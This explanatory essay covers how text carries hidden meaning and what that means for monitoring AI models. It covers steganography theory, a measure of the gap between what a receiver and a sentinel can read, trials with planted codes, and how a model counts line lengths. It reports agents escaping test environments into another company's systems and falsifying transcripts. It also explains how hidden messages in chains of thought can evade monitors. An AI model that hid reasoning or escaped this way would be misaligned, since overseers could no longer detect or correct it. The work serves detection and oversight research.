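# Latent modalities in text and the oversight of AI models

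## How text carries meaning beyond its words

Written text carries meaning in more than its sentences. A train timetable puts much of its information into its columns, and a smiley is a picture made of punctuation. A large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, like the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) receives the sentences and everything else in one stream of characters, called a *channel*. The *surface meaning* of a text is what its words mean when read as ordinary sentences. A *latent modality* is a way of carrying meaning, within a channel, that the channel's usual reader does not attend to, such as a picture inside text that everyone treats as prose.

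This matters for AI safety because much of the checking of AI systems consists of reading. An *overseer* is a person or AI system that checks what a model reads, writes or does. To oversee agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, developers typically have one frontier model watch another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The watching model, called a *monitor*, may read the agent's actions, its *chain of thought* (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer), or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that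 many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in AISI's tests of new models, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated. If text carries meaning where overseers do not look, monitorability can be lower than it appears, even when they have the whole transcript.

### From stored characters to a page, and to a model

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all text on the internet, gives every character its own number, or *code point*. For example, capital T is 84, the at sign is 64, and the space is 32. How these numbers are then processed depends on who will read the text.

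To show text to a person, display software uses each character's number to look up a shape in a font, then draws it. *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, strictly distinguishes the abstract character from the drawn shape, called a *glyph*. Plain text stores the characters and leaves their appearance to the software, so the same text may look different on two screens.

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into chunks, or *tokens*, and replaces each chunk with an integer from a fixed list. The most common method, byte pair encoding, starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together in a sample of text, so frequent words end up as one token and rare strings as several. Different models split text differently. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), the tokeniser of the early model GPT-2 keeps "doctor"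 whole but splits the typing error "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while the tokeniser of another model, ByT5, splits both words into single letters. The model then replaces each integer with a vector, a long list of numbers, and successive layers transform these vectors until the last layer produces a prediction. The model doesn't receive the fonts or pages in which the text appeared. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that a sequence of integers is the only "sensory" input such a model has.

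So the two readers receive different things, and the differences run both ways. The Latin letter a and its Cyrillic twin look the same in most fonts but have different code points. A Spanish ñ can be one code point, or an n followed by a separate code point for the tilde; the person sees one letter either way. Some code points draw nothing at all. Font, size and colour, on the other hand, reach the person and never reach the model, unless somebody has written them into the stream as markup. (Many models also accept images, and a screenshot would give them the drawn page. But that is a second channel, and an overseer with a text transcript does not have it.)

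### A face in five lines

Here is a small face drawn in characters:

```
 _____
/     \
| @ @ |
| \_/ |
\_____/
```

A sighted person recognises it at once. Somebody who has the middle line read aloud symbol by symbol hears "vertical bar, space, at sign, space, at sign, space, vertical bar", and may well have no idea that it is part of a face. In storage that line is seven numbers. A tokeniser might cut it into four pieces, each symbol after the first taking the preceding space along with it:

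```
code points       124  32  64  32  64  32  124
possible tokens   "|"  " @"  " @"  " |"
```

(This cut is only an illustration, since each tokeniser makes its own.)

On the page, the left corner of the mouth is directly below the left eye. In the stream, the eye is the 18th character and the corner is the 26th, because each full line takes up seven characters and a line break. Nothing in the stream marks the two as neighbours, so a reader has to count from the line break before each symbol to find that both come third in their lines.

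Tokens make the counting harder, because an integer doesn't indicate how many characters it represents. The model must have learned in training that a certain integer represents a space and an at sign, and it must then add up such lengths along the line. In the mouth line, a tokeniser could easily merge the underscore with the slash after it, so that the right corner of the mouth, which belongs under the right eye, would be the second half of a token.

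Tokenisers often group characters without regard to a text's layout. *Large Language Models Understand Layout* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could pack up to 81 consecutive spaces into a single token, while Llama 2's could pack at most 15. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes tokenisers that join a table's dividers to the contents of the neighbouring cell, and that merge several objects on a game map into one token, which obscures their coordinates. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) shows a dog drawn in text characters being split into 13 tokens regardless of which strokes sit above which.

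It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from tokens. Jia and colleagues suggest tokenisation as a possible reason models struggle with such pictures, and *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) conjectures that part of the trouble is that a model receives a one-dimensional stream where a person sees a grid. But Hou and colleagues note that models built without fixed tokens still have trouble with tasks about single characters, so better tokenisers alone may not solve the problem. Tokenisation also obscures the alignment without destroying it, since every character of the face can be recovered from its tokens. At least one model demonstrably adds up token lengths to track its place in a line.

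People depend on the display in much the same way. In a font whose letters have different widths, the face loses its shape even though the code points are unchanged.

### Four carriers of meaning

*Layout* is the arrangement of words that still read as words. In an example from Li and colleagues, the question "What is your name?" appears three times in different parts of a page, each time with a different answer below it, and the reader has to give the name in the top-left corner. Removing the extra spaces and line breaks leaves every word intact, but the reader can no longer tell which name was in that corner. Layout also carries meaning in the programming language Python, where moving a line four spaces to the right can change what a program does.

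Text can form *pictures*, in which the characters work as shapes instead of words. *ASCIIBench* (2025) calls these characters "visual primitives rather than semantic tokens". Such pictures are usually called ASCII art, after an old character set with 95 printable characters, and Jia and colleagues trace the origins of ASCII art to the 1860s. Emoticons are an everyday example. Text pictures also have practical uses. A standard tool for logging in to remote computers can draw a security key's fingerprint as a small pattern of symbols, so that the key's owner may notice at a glance if it has changed.

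*Code-like notation* follows the rules of a format instead of the grammar of a sentence. An example is the "<p>" tag that begins a paragraph in a web page. Unlike the face above, a picture in the drawing format SVG needs no alignment. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) uses a smiley that consists of four lines of drawing instructions inside a wrapper: a large yellow circle, two small black ones and a curve. Only a reader who knows the format can work out the face from the coordinates.

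Characters that do not display are also instructions to software. A *variation selector*, for instance, is an invisible code point that determines which form of the preceding character appears, such as whether a heart is a plain black symbol or a red emoji. Phones routinely send variation selectors, and their users see only the heart.

Finally, text can carry meaning through *statistical patterns in wording*. A teacher may recognise an unsigned essay from the pupil's favourite words, sentence length and frequent semicolons. The pattern exists only across many sentences, and nothing on the page looks odd. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so it very likely picks up such patterns, including ones that no person would think to count.

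Collapsing every run of spaces and line breaks into a single space destroys the columns and the character face but leaves the SVG smiley and the pupil's style intact. Rewriting the sentences has roughly the opposite effect. An overseer who cleans a text in one way may therefore leave other kinds of meaning in place.

### Intended or not, unread or unreadable

Whether the writer intended a meaning beyond the words and whether the reader understands it are separate questions that are easily confused.

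Text can carry information that its writer intended, as with the columns of a timetable, or did not intend, as with the pupil's semicolons. Steganography, which means hiding a message so that its presence goes unnoticed, covers only deliberate cases, so it leaves out much of what models might pick up from text. The word "intended" is also harder to apply when the writer is a model. Researchers can often show that a pattern is present and changes what another reader does long before they can show that it served any purpose of the model that wrote it.

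*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses an incident of July 2026 in which AI agents on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their test environments and into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Henry quotes OpenAI's own report, which concluded that its chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity more than a day before the breach, but the monitoring was not running, so readable reasoning went unread. Henry's larger complaint is that nobody examined the model's internal activity either, as far as the published reports show. It is less clear that this activity could have been read, since Henry also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who think that most existing tools for reading internals struggle with long, complicated episodes of this sort.

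Whether a text is unreadable depends on who is reading it. A message in a private code is unreadable to anyone without the key. An invisible variation selector is merely unread, since any program that lists code points will show it. Finding an unread carrier only requires someone to look, which may take little effort, but reading an unreadable one requires a key or a tool that may not exist.

### Why a monitor can miss what is in front of it

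One might expect a monitor that is itself a language model to escape most of this. It takes in the same stream as the agent, including characters that no person would see. (Its tokeniser may cut the stream in other places, but the characters are the same.)

A monitor may overlook a picture made of text characters because its task is to judge an agent's conduct. AISI says effective monitoring should detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and unsanctioned strategies, none of which concerns how a text is written. If a developer uses a monitor to check whether an agent is about to delete files without permission, a picture in a comment in the agent's code will affect the verdict only if the monitor recognises it, connects it with deleting files, and gives it some weight. Even a monitor that can recognise a face drawn in characters may not mention it unprompted.

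Recovering this meaning can also take a lot of computation. Hou and colleagues gave models logs of single keystrokes and asked for the text that the typing would produce. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, got none of them exactly right. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, got 94%, but it used about 2,100 tokens per problem on the keystroke tasks, compared with 21 for DeepSeek-V3. A smaller reasoning budget also sharply lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini. These were models from 2024 and 2025 solving puzzles, and newer ones need less help. Still, cost will probably limit monitors too, because a monitor has to read everything an agent writes, and no developer will pay for it to go through every line character by character on the small chance of finding something.

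### False reasoning and unwritten computation

People often mix up hidden meaning with two other problems, and the remedies are different.

A chain of thought can misreport the reasoning behind an answer. A model may write that it checked a file when it did not, or give a respectable reason for a choice it made on other grounds. The literal meaning of such a text is false, but the text has no hidden meaning. Something similar happened to transcripts in the Hugging Face incident. Henry reports that, by the count of the evaluation group METR, agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

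A model can also work something out without writing it down, much as a person can add 17 and 25 in their head. Each pass through the model's layers does some computation, so the model may give an answer without any reasoning text.

Hidden meaning, a false chain of thought and unwritten computation can be told apart by what a reader would need to detect them. A reader who could decode anything in a transcript would recover hidden meaning. To detect a false chain of thought, the same reader would have to compare it with something outside the text, such as a log of what the agent did. Unwritten computation leaves nothing in the transcript to decode, so the reader would have to look inside the model.

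*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring written reasoning while acknowledging that some misbehaviour will go undetected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two quantities that match the distinction here fairly well. One is how much a model can solve with no written reasoning, which relates to unwritten computation. This rises as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. The other is how far a model can control what its written reasoning looks like, which relates to both hidden meaning and false reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text that models have written can both increase it. Although OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies, it concludes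 that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers who look inside a model study the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Their basic unit is the *feature*, a direction in these vectors that responds to a recognisable concept or property.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for extracting features. It is a small network that researchers train to take a vector x from some layer of the model and rebuild it by way of a much longer list of numbers:

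x̂ = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x)

The matrix W_enc turns x into that longer list, with one entry per candidate feature. ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, and W_dec builds x̂, an approximation of x, from the remaining entries. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises the use of many entries at once, so each vector has to be rebuilt from a few active features. Researchers then infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. Tarng and colleagues found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to the eyes of a face drawn in text characters, to eyes in SVG code, and to prose about eyes in several languages. An at sign activates this feature only if the lines that make up the head come before it.

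A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a known property of the text from the model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues trained one on the same model to estimate how many characters had passed since the last line break. Using the activity after the first layer, it explained 98.5% of the variation. They warn against reading too much into this linear fit, because closer study showed that the model represents the count along a curve that twists through several dimensions. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not what form it takes or whether the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the output changes. A probe also has the same limitation as the monitor, since it finds only the property that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody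 was looking for, but somebody then has to work out what they are.

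## What theory says about detecting hidden messages

Cryptographers have worked on a simplified version of the overseer's problem since the 1980s. *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) describes two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will separate them at the first sign of a secret message. An encrypted letter would look like gibberish and give them away, so they have to hide their messages in letters that seem ordinary. To stop them, the warden only needs to detect that a hidden message exists and doesn't have to work out what it says.

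The original hiding place was the string of digits that proves who sent a message. As Simmons recalled in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the prisoners could use some of these digits to carry a secret message instead. This weakened the proof of identity but left the open message unchanged, and detecting that a secret message existed could be as hard as attacking the underlying cipher.

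### A distance between two kinds of text

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's job into a statistical test. The overseer has one text and two possible explanations for it: either an ordinary writer produced it, or somebody hid a message in it. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an ordinary writer produces the text x, and P_S(x) the probability that a writer with a hidden message does. The security of a hiding scheme is then the *relative entropy* between the two:

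D(P_C || P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂( P_C(x) / P_S(x) )

The sum runs over all possible texts. For each text, the logarithm measures, in bits, the strength of the evidence that the text is ordinary. D is the average of this evidence over ordinary texts. If D is zero, the two sets of probabilities are identical, and Cachin calls the scheme *perfectly secure*.

Suppose a letter has forty places where either of two wordings would do, such as "big" or "large". Each place can carry one bit (a yes or no), so the letter can carry at most 40 bits, enough for five characters of ordinary computer text. A well-encrypted message looks like a series of coin tosses. If ordinary writers also use the two wordings equally often, letters with messages have the same statistics as letters without, and D is zero.

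Now suppose that ordinary writers prefer "big" 60% of the time. The coin tosses stand out a little:

D = 0.6 · log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits per choice

Over forty independent choices, this adds up to about 1.2 bits, which is weak evidence. An ordinary letter will have "big" in about 24 of the forty places and a message-bearing one in about 20, but either count typically varies by three by chance. If half of all letters carry messages, the best possible test classifies about 74% of them correctly. With a thousand places, the counts would be about 600 and 500, chance would typically move them by about 16, and the test would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

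Detection improves with length because the evidence from independent choices adds up faster than the random variation. Cachin applies Stein's lemma to steganography to show how fast it improves. If the overseer accepts a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing a message over n choices eventually shrinks like 2^(−nD). When D is 0.029 bits per choice, that chance halves about every 34 choices.

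A strict ban on false alarms is much more costly. Cachin shows that an overseer who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the hidden messages, or 45% in the forty-place letter. (In this example the overseer in fact misses all of them, because an innocent writer could produce any sequence of wordings.)

If the prisoners know about the 60/40 preference, they can choose a code that reproduces it, which brings D back to zero. Each choice then carries at most 0.971 bits, so the letter carries 38.8 bits instead of 40. The loss of about 1.2 bits exactly equals the evidence they would otherwise have given away. At least in this simple case, a hider who knows the statistics of ordinary text can become undetectable with very little loss of capacity.

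### Where the reference comes from

Both sides of this calculation depend on the 60% figure. An overseer who doesn't know how often ordinary writers use "big" can't tell whether 20 out of 40 is suspicious. In general, the test needs a *reference distribution*, meaning the probability of each text if nobody were hiding anything.

Cachin acknowledged how much depends on this. If ordinary messages were random strings of bits, encrypted ones would be perfectly secure by his definition, but he notes that no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. He also gives an example in which the content of a message is perfectly secret but its presence can always be detected. Ordinary strings have an even number of ones and strings with a message in them have an odd number, so anyone can tell them apart by counting the ones.

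*Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, makes weaker assumptions about both the sender and the warden. The warden has no formula for ordinary communication, but can draw as many samples of it as time permits. A hiding scheme is secure if no warden with realistic computing power can tell its output from ordinary samples noticeably better than by guessing. The paper proves that such schemes exist if and only if *one-way functions* exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes it. The sender only selects among messages that the channel could have produced anyway, and never alters them. The paper also shows that a hidden message can survive a warden who changes the text, if the changes are limited.

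Hopper and colleagues stress that the weak point is the sampling, because the sender must be able to draw ordinary messages independently and to go back and draw again from the same point. A person can't really do that, and a real warden would exploit that limitation. A language model comes much closer, since software can restart it from the same point any number of times and read off the probability of each next token. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) uses this to encode a hidden message in a model's choice of tokens without changing the probabilities of the resulting text.

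Under perfect security, every text is exactly as likely with a hidden message as without one, so no person or model who inspects only the text can do better than guess, however much computing power they have. Longer texts don't help, because the added text provides no evidence either. To do better, an overseer would have to change the text, look inside the model that wrote it, or watch what the text enables its readers to do. This result assumes that the sender controls the probabilities precisely and shares a key with the receiver. It doesn't show that any model hides messages this way of its own accord.

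An overseer usually has no reference distribution for a model's chain of thought. Building one would require collecting reasoning texts that hide nothing, which means already being able to tell whether a text hides something. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They add that normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods, so a reference from one model may be wrong for the next. In practice, researchers often ask another model whether a piece of reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. That model may flag odd wording that is a harmless leftover of training, or miss a hidden message that looks normal.

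### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues start instead from the prisoners' motive. People hide messages to get something done, so a hidden message that matters should change what its reader can do. An overseer who finds nothing wrong with a text can still test whether it helps one reader more than another.

For this they need a measure of how much a text helps. They adapt the idea of *usable information* from Xu and colleagues (2020):

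I = (best average score with the text) − (best average score without it)

The score can be anything the overseer cares about, such as the share of questions that a reader answers correctly, and "best" means the highest score that a reader of a given kind can achieve. In Shannon's information theory, a text can carry as much information after encryption as before. But its usable information is zero for a reader without the key, just as a French text may have none for a reader who knows only English. Translating the French text into English creates usable information for that reader, whereas no fixed processing of a text can increase relative entropy.

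The comparison involves two readers. The *receiver* knows the code, if there is one. For a chain of thought, the receiver is the model that wrote it, since the model uses the text to reach its own answer. The *sentinel* is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code. The *steganographic gap* is the difference in how much the text helps them:

gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = (I_rec − I_sen) / I_rec

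Suppose the receiver answers 40% of some questions correctly without the text and 80% with it, while the sentinel goes from 40% to 50%. The text raises the receiver's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10. The gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75, meaning that the sentinel's gain was three quarters smaller than the receiver's. A clear, honest explanation might take both readers from 40% to 80%, which is just as useful to the receiver but gives a gap of zero.

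The older theory is a special case in which both readers try to tell whether a text carries a message. Suppose that half of the letters in the forty-place example carry messages. Anwar and colleagues assume that the receiver can always tell, so seeing the letter raises the receiver's score from 50% to 100%. The best possible sentinel reaches 74%, which makes the normalised gap between the two readers about 0.53. Under perfect disguise, which defeats every test of the text itself, the sentinel stays at 50% and the normalised gap reaches its maximum of 1.

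This approach requires the overseer to have access to the receiver. A prison warden would have to persuade the second prisoner to take a test, but a developer can rerun its own model with and without the reasoning text, in a setting where the answers have no real consequences, and give the same text to a sentinel.

### Trials with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes and ciphers they planted themselves, because they consider the steganographic abilities of current models to be just beginning to emerge. The results therefore show whether the gap responds to hidden content, but not how often models hide anything.

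In the simplest trial, the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning for about 1,300 school arithmetic problems. It then had to answer immediately, either from the question alone or with its reasoning included. Including the reasoning raised its accuracy from about 32% to 91%. The sentinel read a copy of the reasoning with the numbers spelled out and some words in Rot13, a toy cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet. One sentinel was the same 14B model, and another was the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The receiver's gain was always close to 59 percentage points. The table gives the sentinels' gains and the gaps in the same units.

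| Words in cipher | Gain, equal sentinel | Gap | Gain, smaller sentinel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | −1.0 | 77.9 | −19.1 |
| A quarter | 53.4 | 5.2 | 60.7 | −2.5 |
| Half | 34.9 | 23.9 | 34.1 | 24.6 |
| All | 0 | 59.2 | 0 | 58.9 |

With the equal sentinel, the gap grew steadily with the amount of cipher, as it should. The smaller sentinel solved only 15% of the problems on its own, so it had much more to gain from a readable solution, which hid the effect of the cipher. Its gap was still negative when a quarter of the words were in cipher, so an overseer who relied on it would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

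A second set of trials used code words. The task was to track a coin through a series of flips, and Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one that wrote plainly, one with a code word for each side of the coin, and one with two code words for each side. When the same version was both receiver and sentinel, the gap was about zero. With the two-word version as receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the plain version was the sentinel and 0.29 when the one-word version was. With the one-word version as receiver and the plain version as sentinel, it was 0.70. The sentinel lacked two code words in both of the last two pairings, so the gap evidently depends on more than how much of the code the sentinel lacks.

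Sentinels identified the code words more often when they had to think for longer about the coded text, and the gap shrank. Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite the coded reasoning in plain terms. This raised the sentinel's gain from 3.5 points to 48 and left the receiver's at 51, so the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06.

The results were less clear with stronger models and a harder cipher. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher while planting a backdoor in a program, then asked readers to find the secret input that would trigger it. After 5,000 training examples, the receiver found the input 87% of the time with the help of the reasoning. An ordinary GPT-4.1 managed 80%, but the more advanced GPT-5 only 30%. In the transcripts, GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, perhaps because its safety training discourages it from handling text like this. The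 calculation counts a refusal as an inability to read, so at least part of GPT-5's large gap does not reflect how well the cipher hid the input.

The normalised gap can mislead here too. With 6,000 examples, it rose from 0.65 to its maximum of 1.00 against GPT-5. But the receiver found the input only 24% of the time, and the gap in percentage points fell from 56 to 24. A text can score the maximum while conveying little even to its intended reader, so both figures are worth reporting.

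### Format, wording and tone

Another group of trials used ordinary-looking prose. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then to accept or reject each applicant based on the summary. In this artificial dataset, nationality determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances indicated it only about 70% of the time. The summaries conveyed nationality in one of six ways. Two used formatting, for example by using numbered lists for one nationality and dashes for the other. Two used the choice of words or sentence form, and two used meaning, for example by presenting the same facts favourably or unfavourably.

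The receiver decided correctly every time. The sentinel, trained on 1,500 summaries without codes, was right 68% of the time on summaries of that kind. On the coded summaries, it was 27 to 52 points less accurate than the receiver, so comparing the two detected all six codes. Automatically rewording the summaries was less reliable. It barely affected the codes based on meaning, and the more thorough of two rewording methods also damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries.

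The largest gap, 52 points, was partly due to style. The summaries with that code were longer and more hedged than anything the sentinel had learned from, and it accepted everybody. When it had to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduces the gap to about 35 points. A sentinel can therefore do badly because a text is unfamiliar, whether or not the text hides anything.

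In a related trial, Anwar and colleagues used tone as the code. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write warm summaries of applicants of one nationality and cool summaries of applicants of the other. The trained model could make the right decision from the summary 88% of the time, but so could the original model, which had never learned the code. The gap was therefore not positive, and by their definition the summaries were not steganographic, because any capable reader can pick up the tone.

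An overseer who only checked the summaries for mentions of nationality would have found none, even though their tone carried the information that decided the outcome. The gap compares two readers who are both trying to use the text for the same task, so it will be zero for a meaning that the sentinel could recognise but hasn't looked for, such as a picture it would identify if asked. To find out what an actual monitor misses, a developer would probably have to make that monitor the sentinel, with its usual instructions and budget. Anwar and colleagues similarly suggest using human overseers as the sentinel, in which case the gap would measure how much useful information in a text humans can't extract.

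### Conditions for trusting the gap

The sentinel has to match the receiver in everything except knowledge of the code. Otherwise, a gap can appear between them even when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement that contains no hidden message. A receiver who can interpret it guesses a yes-or-no answer correctly 69% of the time, while a sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points. The researchers recommend trying several sentinels of different abilities, since a gap that persists against very capable ones is stronger evidence of hiding.

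It may be hard to find a good match for a developer's strongest model. A copy is equally capable, but it can also read the code, so the gap will be zero, as it was in the coin trials. An earlier version may be unable to read the code, but further training usually changes a model's other abilities too. Tests also don't reveal the best that either reader can do. Innocent text will look suspicious if the sentinel underperforms, and if the receiver does, perhaps deliberately, the gap shrinks and hidden content may go unnoticed.

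The choice of task matters just as much. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so when the arithmetic reasoning kept its numerals, the sentinel could still find the answers. Even when every word was enciphered, the gap in accuracy between the receiver and the sentinel on arithmetic was under one point. In half of the reasoning texts, Anwar and colleagues had also inserted a sentence in which the model said it was being evaluated, and they asked both readers whether it was there. The receiver was right 95% of the time and the sentinel 50%, a gap of 45 points.

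Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces zero gap on every listed task but a positive gap on a task outside the list. Such a message has to be useless for everything on the list, however, so each added task leaves fewer possibilities. The gap also doesn't measure hidden content that has no bearing on any task, such as a watermark that records which company's model wrote a text. This may suit an overseer who is worried about harm. In practice, each task also needs correct answers to score the readers against, which are easy to supply for arithmetic or planted sentences but often not for a question like what an agent intends to do next.

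Finally, the hidden content has to affect what the receiver does during the test. A receiver that stores an instruction and acts on it a week later will show no gap then. The content may also be useless until something else arrives. Suppose the right answer is yes or no, and a coin will be tossed after the test. The hidden message encodes only whether the answer will match the coin, with heads standing for yes. The receiver can't infer anything about the answer from the message until the coin lands, so the gap during the test is zero even though the receiver can work out the answer afterwards. Anwar and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a test can miss hidden content if it leaves out some circumstance of real use. They note that this circumstance could be the model's awareness of whether somebody is testing it.

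## How models represent layout and pictures in text

An overseer can measure the steganographic gap without knowing how either reader reaches its answers. Looking inside a model can show what it takes from a text, including information that doesn't appear in its output. Researchers have done this in most detail for one feature of layout, the place where a line of text has to end.

Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a new line starts when the next word would exceed it. A person can see the margin, but a model has to predict the line break, like any other token, without being given the line width or any character counts.

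### From token lengths to a line break

When the opening of the Gettysburg Address is wrapped to a maximum width of 40 characters, the first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which uses 34. Adding a space and "fathers" would bring it to 42, so the line has to end after "our". To predict this break, a model that has already read some text of the same width needs the number of characters on the line so far (34), the maximum width (40), the number of characters left (6), and the length of the next word with its space (8).

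Models use *attention heads* for much of the work of representing layout and pictures in text. These components bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head scores every earlier token and draws mostly on those with the highest scores.

The model estimates how many characters a line has used from the lengths of its tokens. Each token's vector reflects roughly how many characters the token has, and heads in the first layer combine these lengths into a running total since the last line break. In effect, they multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. If each word in the Gettysburg line is one token that includes the space before it, seven tokens give an initial estimate of 28. Three of them (" score", " seven" and " years") are two characters longer than average, which brings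 the total to 34.

Several attention heads compute the count together, each covering a different stretch of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that five heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variation in the count. Eleven heads across the first two layers explain 97%.

For the width, the model relies on earlier lines. At each line break, it stores the length of the line that has just ended. One line isn't enough to settle the width, because a line shows only that its own words fitted and that the next word didn't. If nothing comes before the Gettysburg passage, the possible widths narrow like this:

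| Last word on the line | Characters used | Next word | Total if it stayed | Widths still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| our | 34 | fathers | 42 | 34 to 41 |
| continent, | 40 | a | 42 | 40 or 41 |
| and | 39 | dedicated | 49 | 40 or 41 |
| all | 37 | men | 41 | 40 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line, about as soon as the evidence allows. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't be sure of the fourth break here, since "men" would have fitted if the width were 41. How the model combines the evidence from several lines is not known, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest it might use the length of the longest line so far, or an average that favours recent lines.

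The model then has to compare the count with the width. An attention head computes its score by multiplying the current token's vector by one matrix and the earlier token's vector by another, and taking the inner product of the results, a number that is large when two vectors point the same way:

score = (W_Q · c_i) · (W_K · w_k)

Here c_i is the vector for a count of i characters at the current token, and w_k is the vector for a width of k at the last line break. In certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads*, the two matrices rotate the count vectors relative to the width vectors so that the score peaks when k is a little larger than i. With 34 characters used, a head tuned to a gap of six would respond most to a width of 40. The same head would respond to 94 characters in a line of 100, so the method works for any width.

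A single boundary head's output is ambiguous about how many characters are left in the line. One head that the researchers examined had about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses sets of about three heads, each tuned to a different number of remaining characters, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values that matter near the end of a line.

Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word it predicts. About nine tenths of the way through its layers, it represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average vectors and applied it to real text. The boundary correctly ranked a place that needed a line break against one that didn't 91% of the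 time. Some of the errors come from the model's predictions of the next word, and the researchers think words of several tokens involve further steps they couldn't see.

This last step depends on meaning as well as layout. One test passage in Gurnee and colleagues has lines of up to 50 characters and stops 42 characters into a line, where the next word should be the name of element 13. "Aluminum" doesn't fit, so the model breaks the line. In a twin passage about element 50, "tin" fits, and the model writes it. The two passages have the same layout up to that point, so getting the line break right takes some knowledge of chemistry.

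### The count as a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts from 1 to 150 with ten features that each respond to a range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. This scheme falls between representing all counts along a single direction and giving each count its own direction. The ranges get wider as the count grows, so the model distinguishes short lengths more finely than long ones.

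To see the overall shape, the researchers averaged the model's vectors at each of the 150 counts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation. In these six dimensions, the 150 averages form a twisting curve that looks in part like a spring. The ten features are spaced along it, and blending the two or three that are active at any moment reproduces the points in between.

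Placing the counts on a curve avoids two problems with placing them on a straight line. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would either be too close together to tell apart or need enormous vectors at the far end. A curve also lets the boundary heads detect when a line of text is about to end, because it can be rotated until each count lines up with the width just ahead of it. Multiplying positions on a straight line would not work, since 34 times 100 is larger than 34 times 40, although the end of the text line is much closer in the second case.

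To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues altered the vectors. When they erased the six-dimensional part in an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also erased six random dimensions. Then, in the passage about aluminum, they replaced the model's representation of "42 characters used" with its average representation of another count. Changing only the original six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is strong evidence that the model uses the curve, at least for this task.

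The representation is also somewhat imprecise. Probes that predict the exact count from the activity after an early layer are typically off by about five characters, though the next few layers make the estimate more precise.

### Visual illusions

Gurnee and colleagues used what they knew about how the model counts to look for text that would make it miscount. Git, a program that tracks changes to files, marks the position of a change with two at signs, @@. They noticed that some counting heads normally look back from one line break to the previous one, but look back to the @@ if the text contains it. This makes sense in a record of changes, because the line that matters may begin after the marker.

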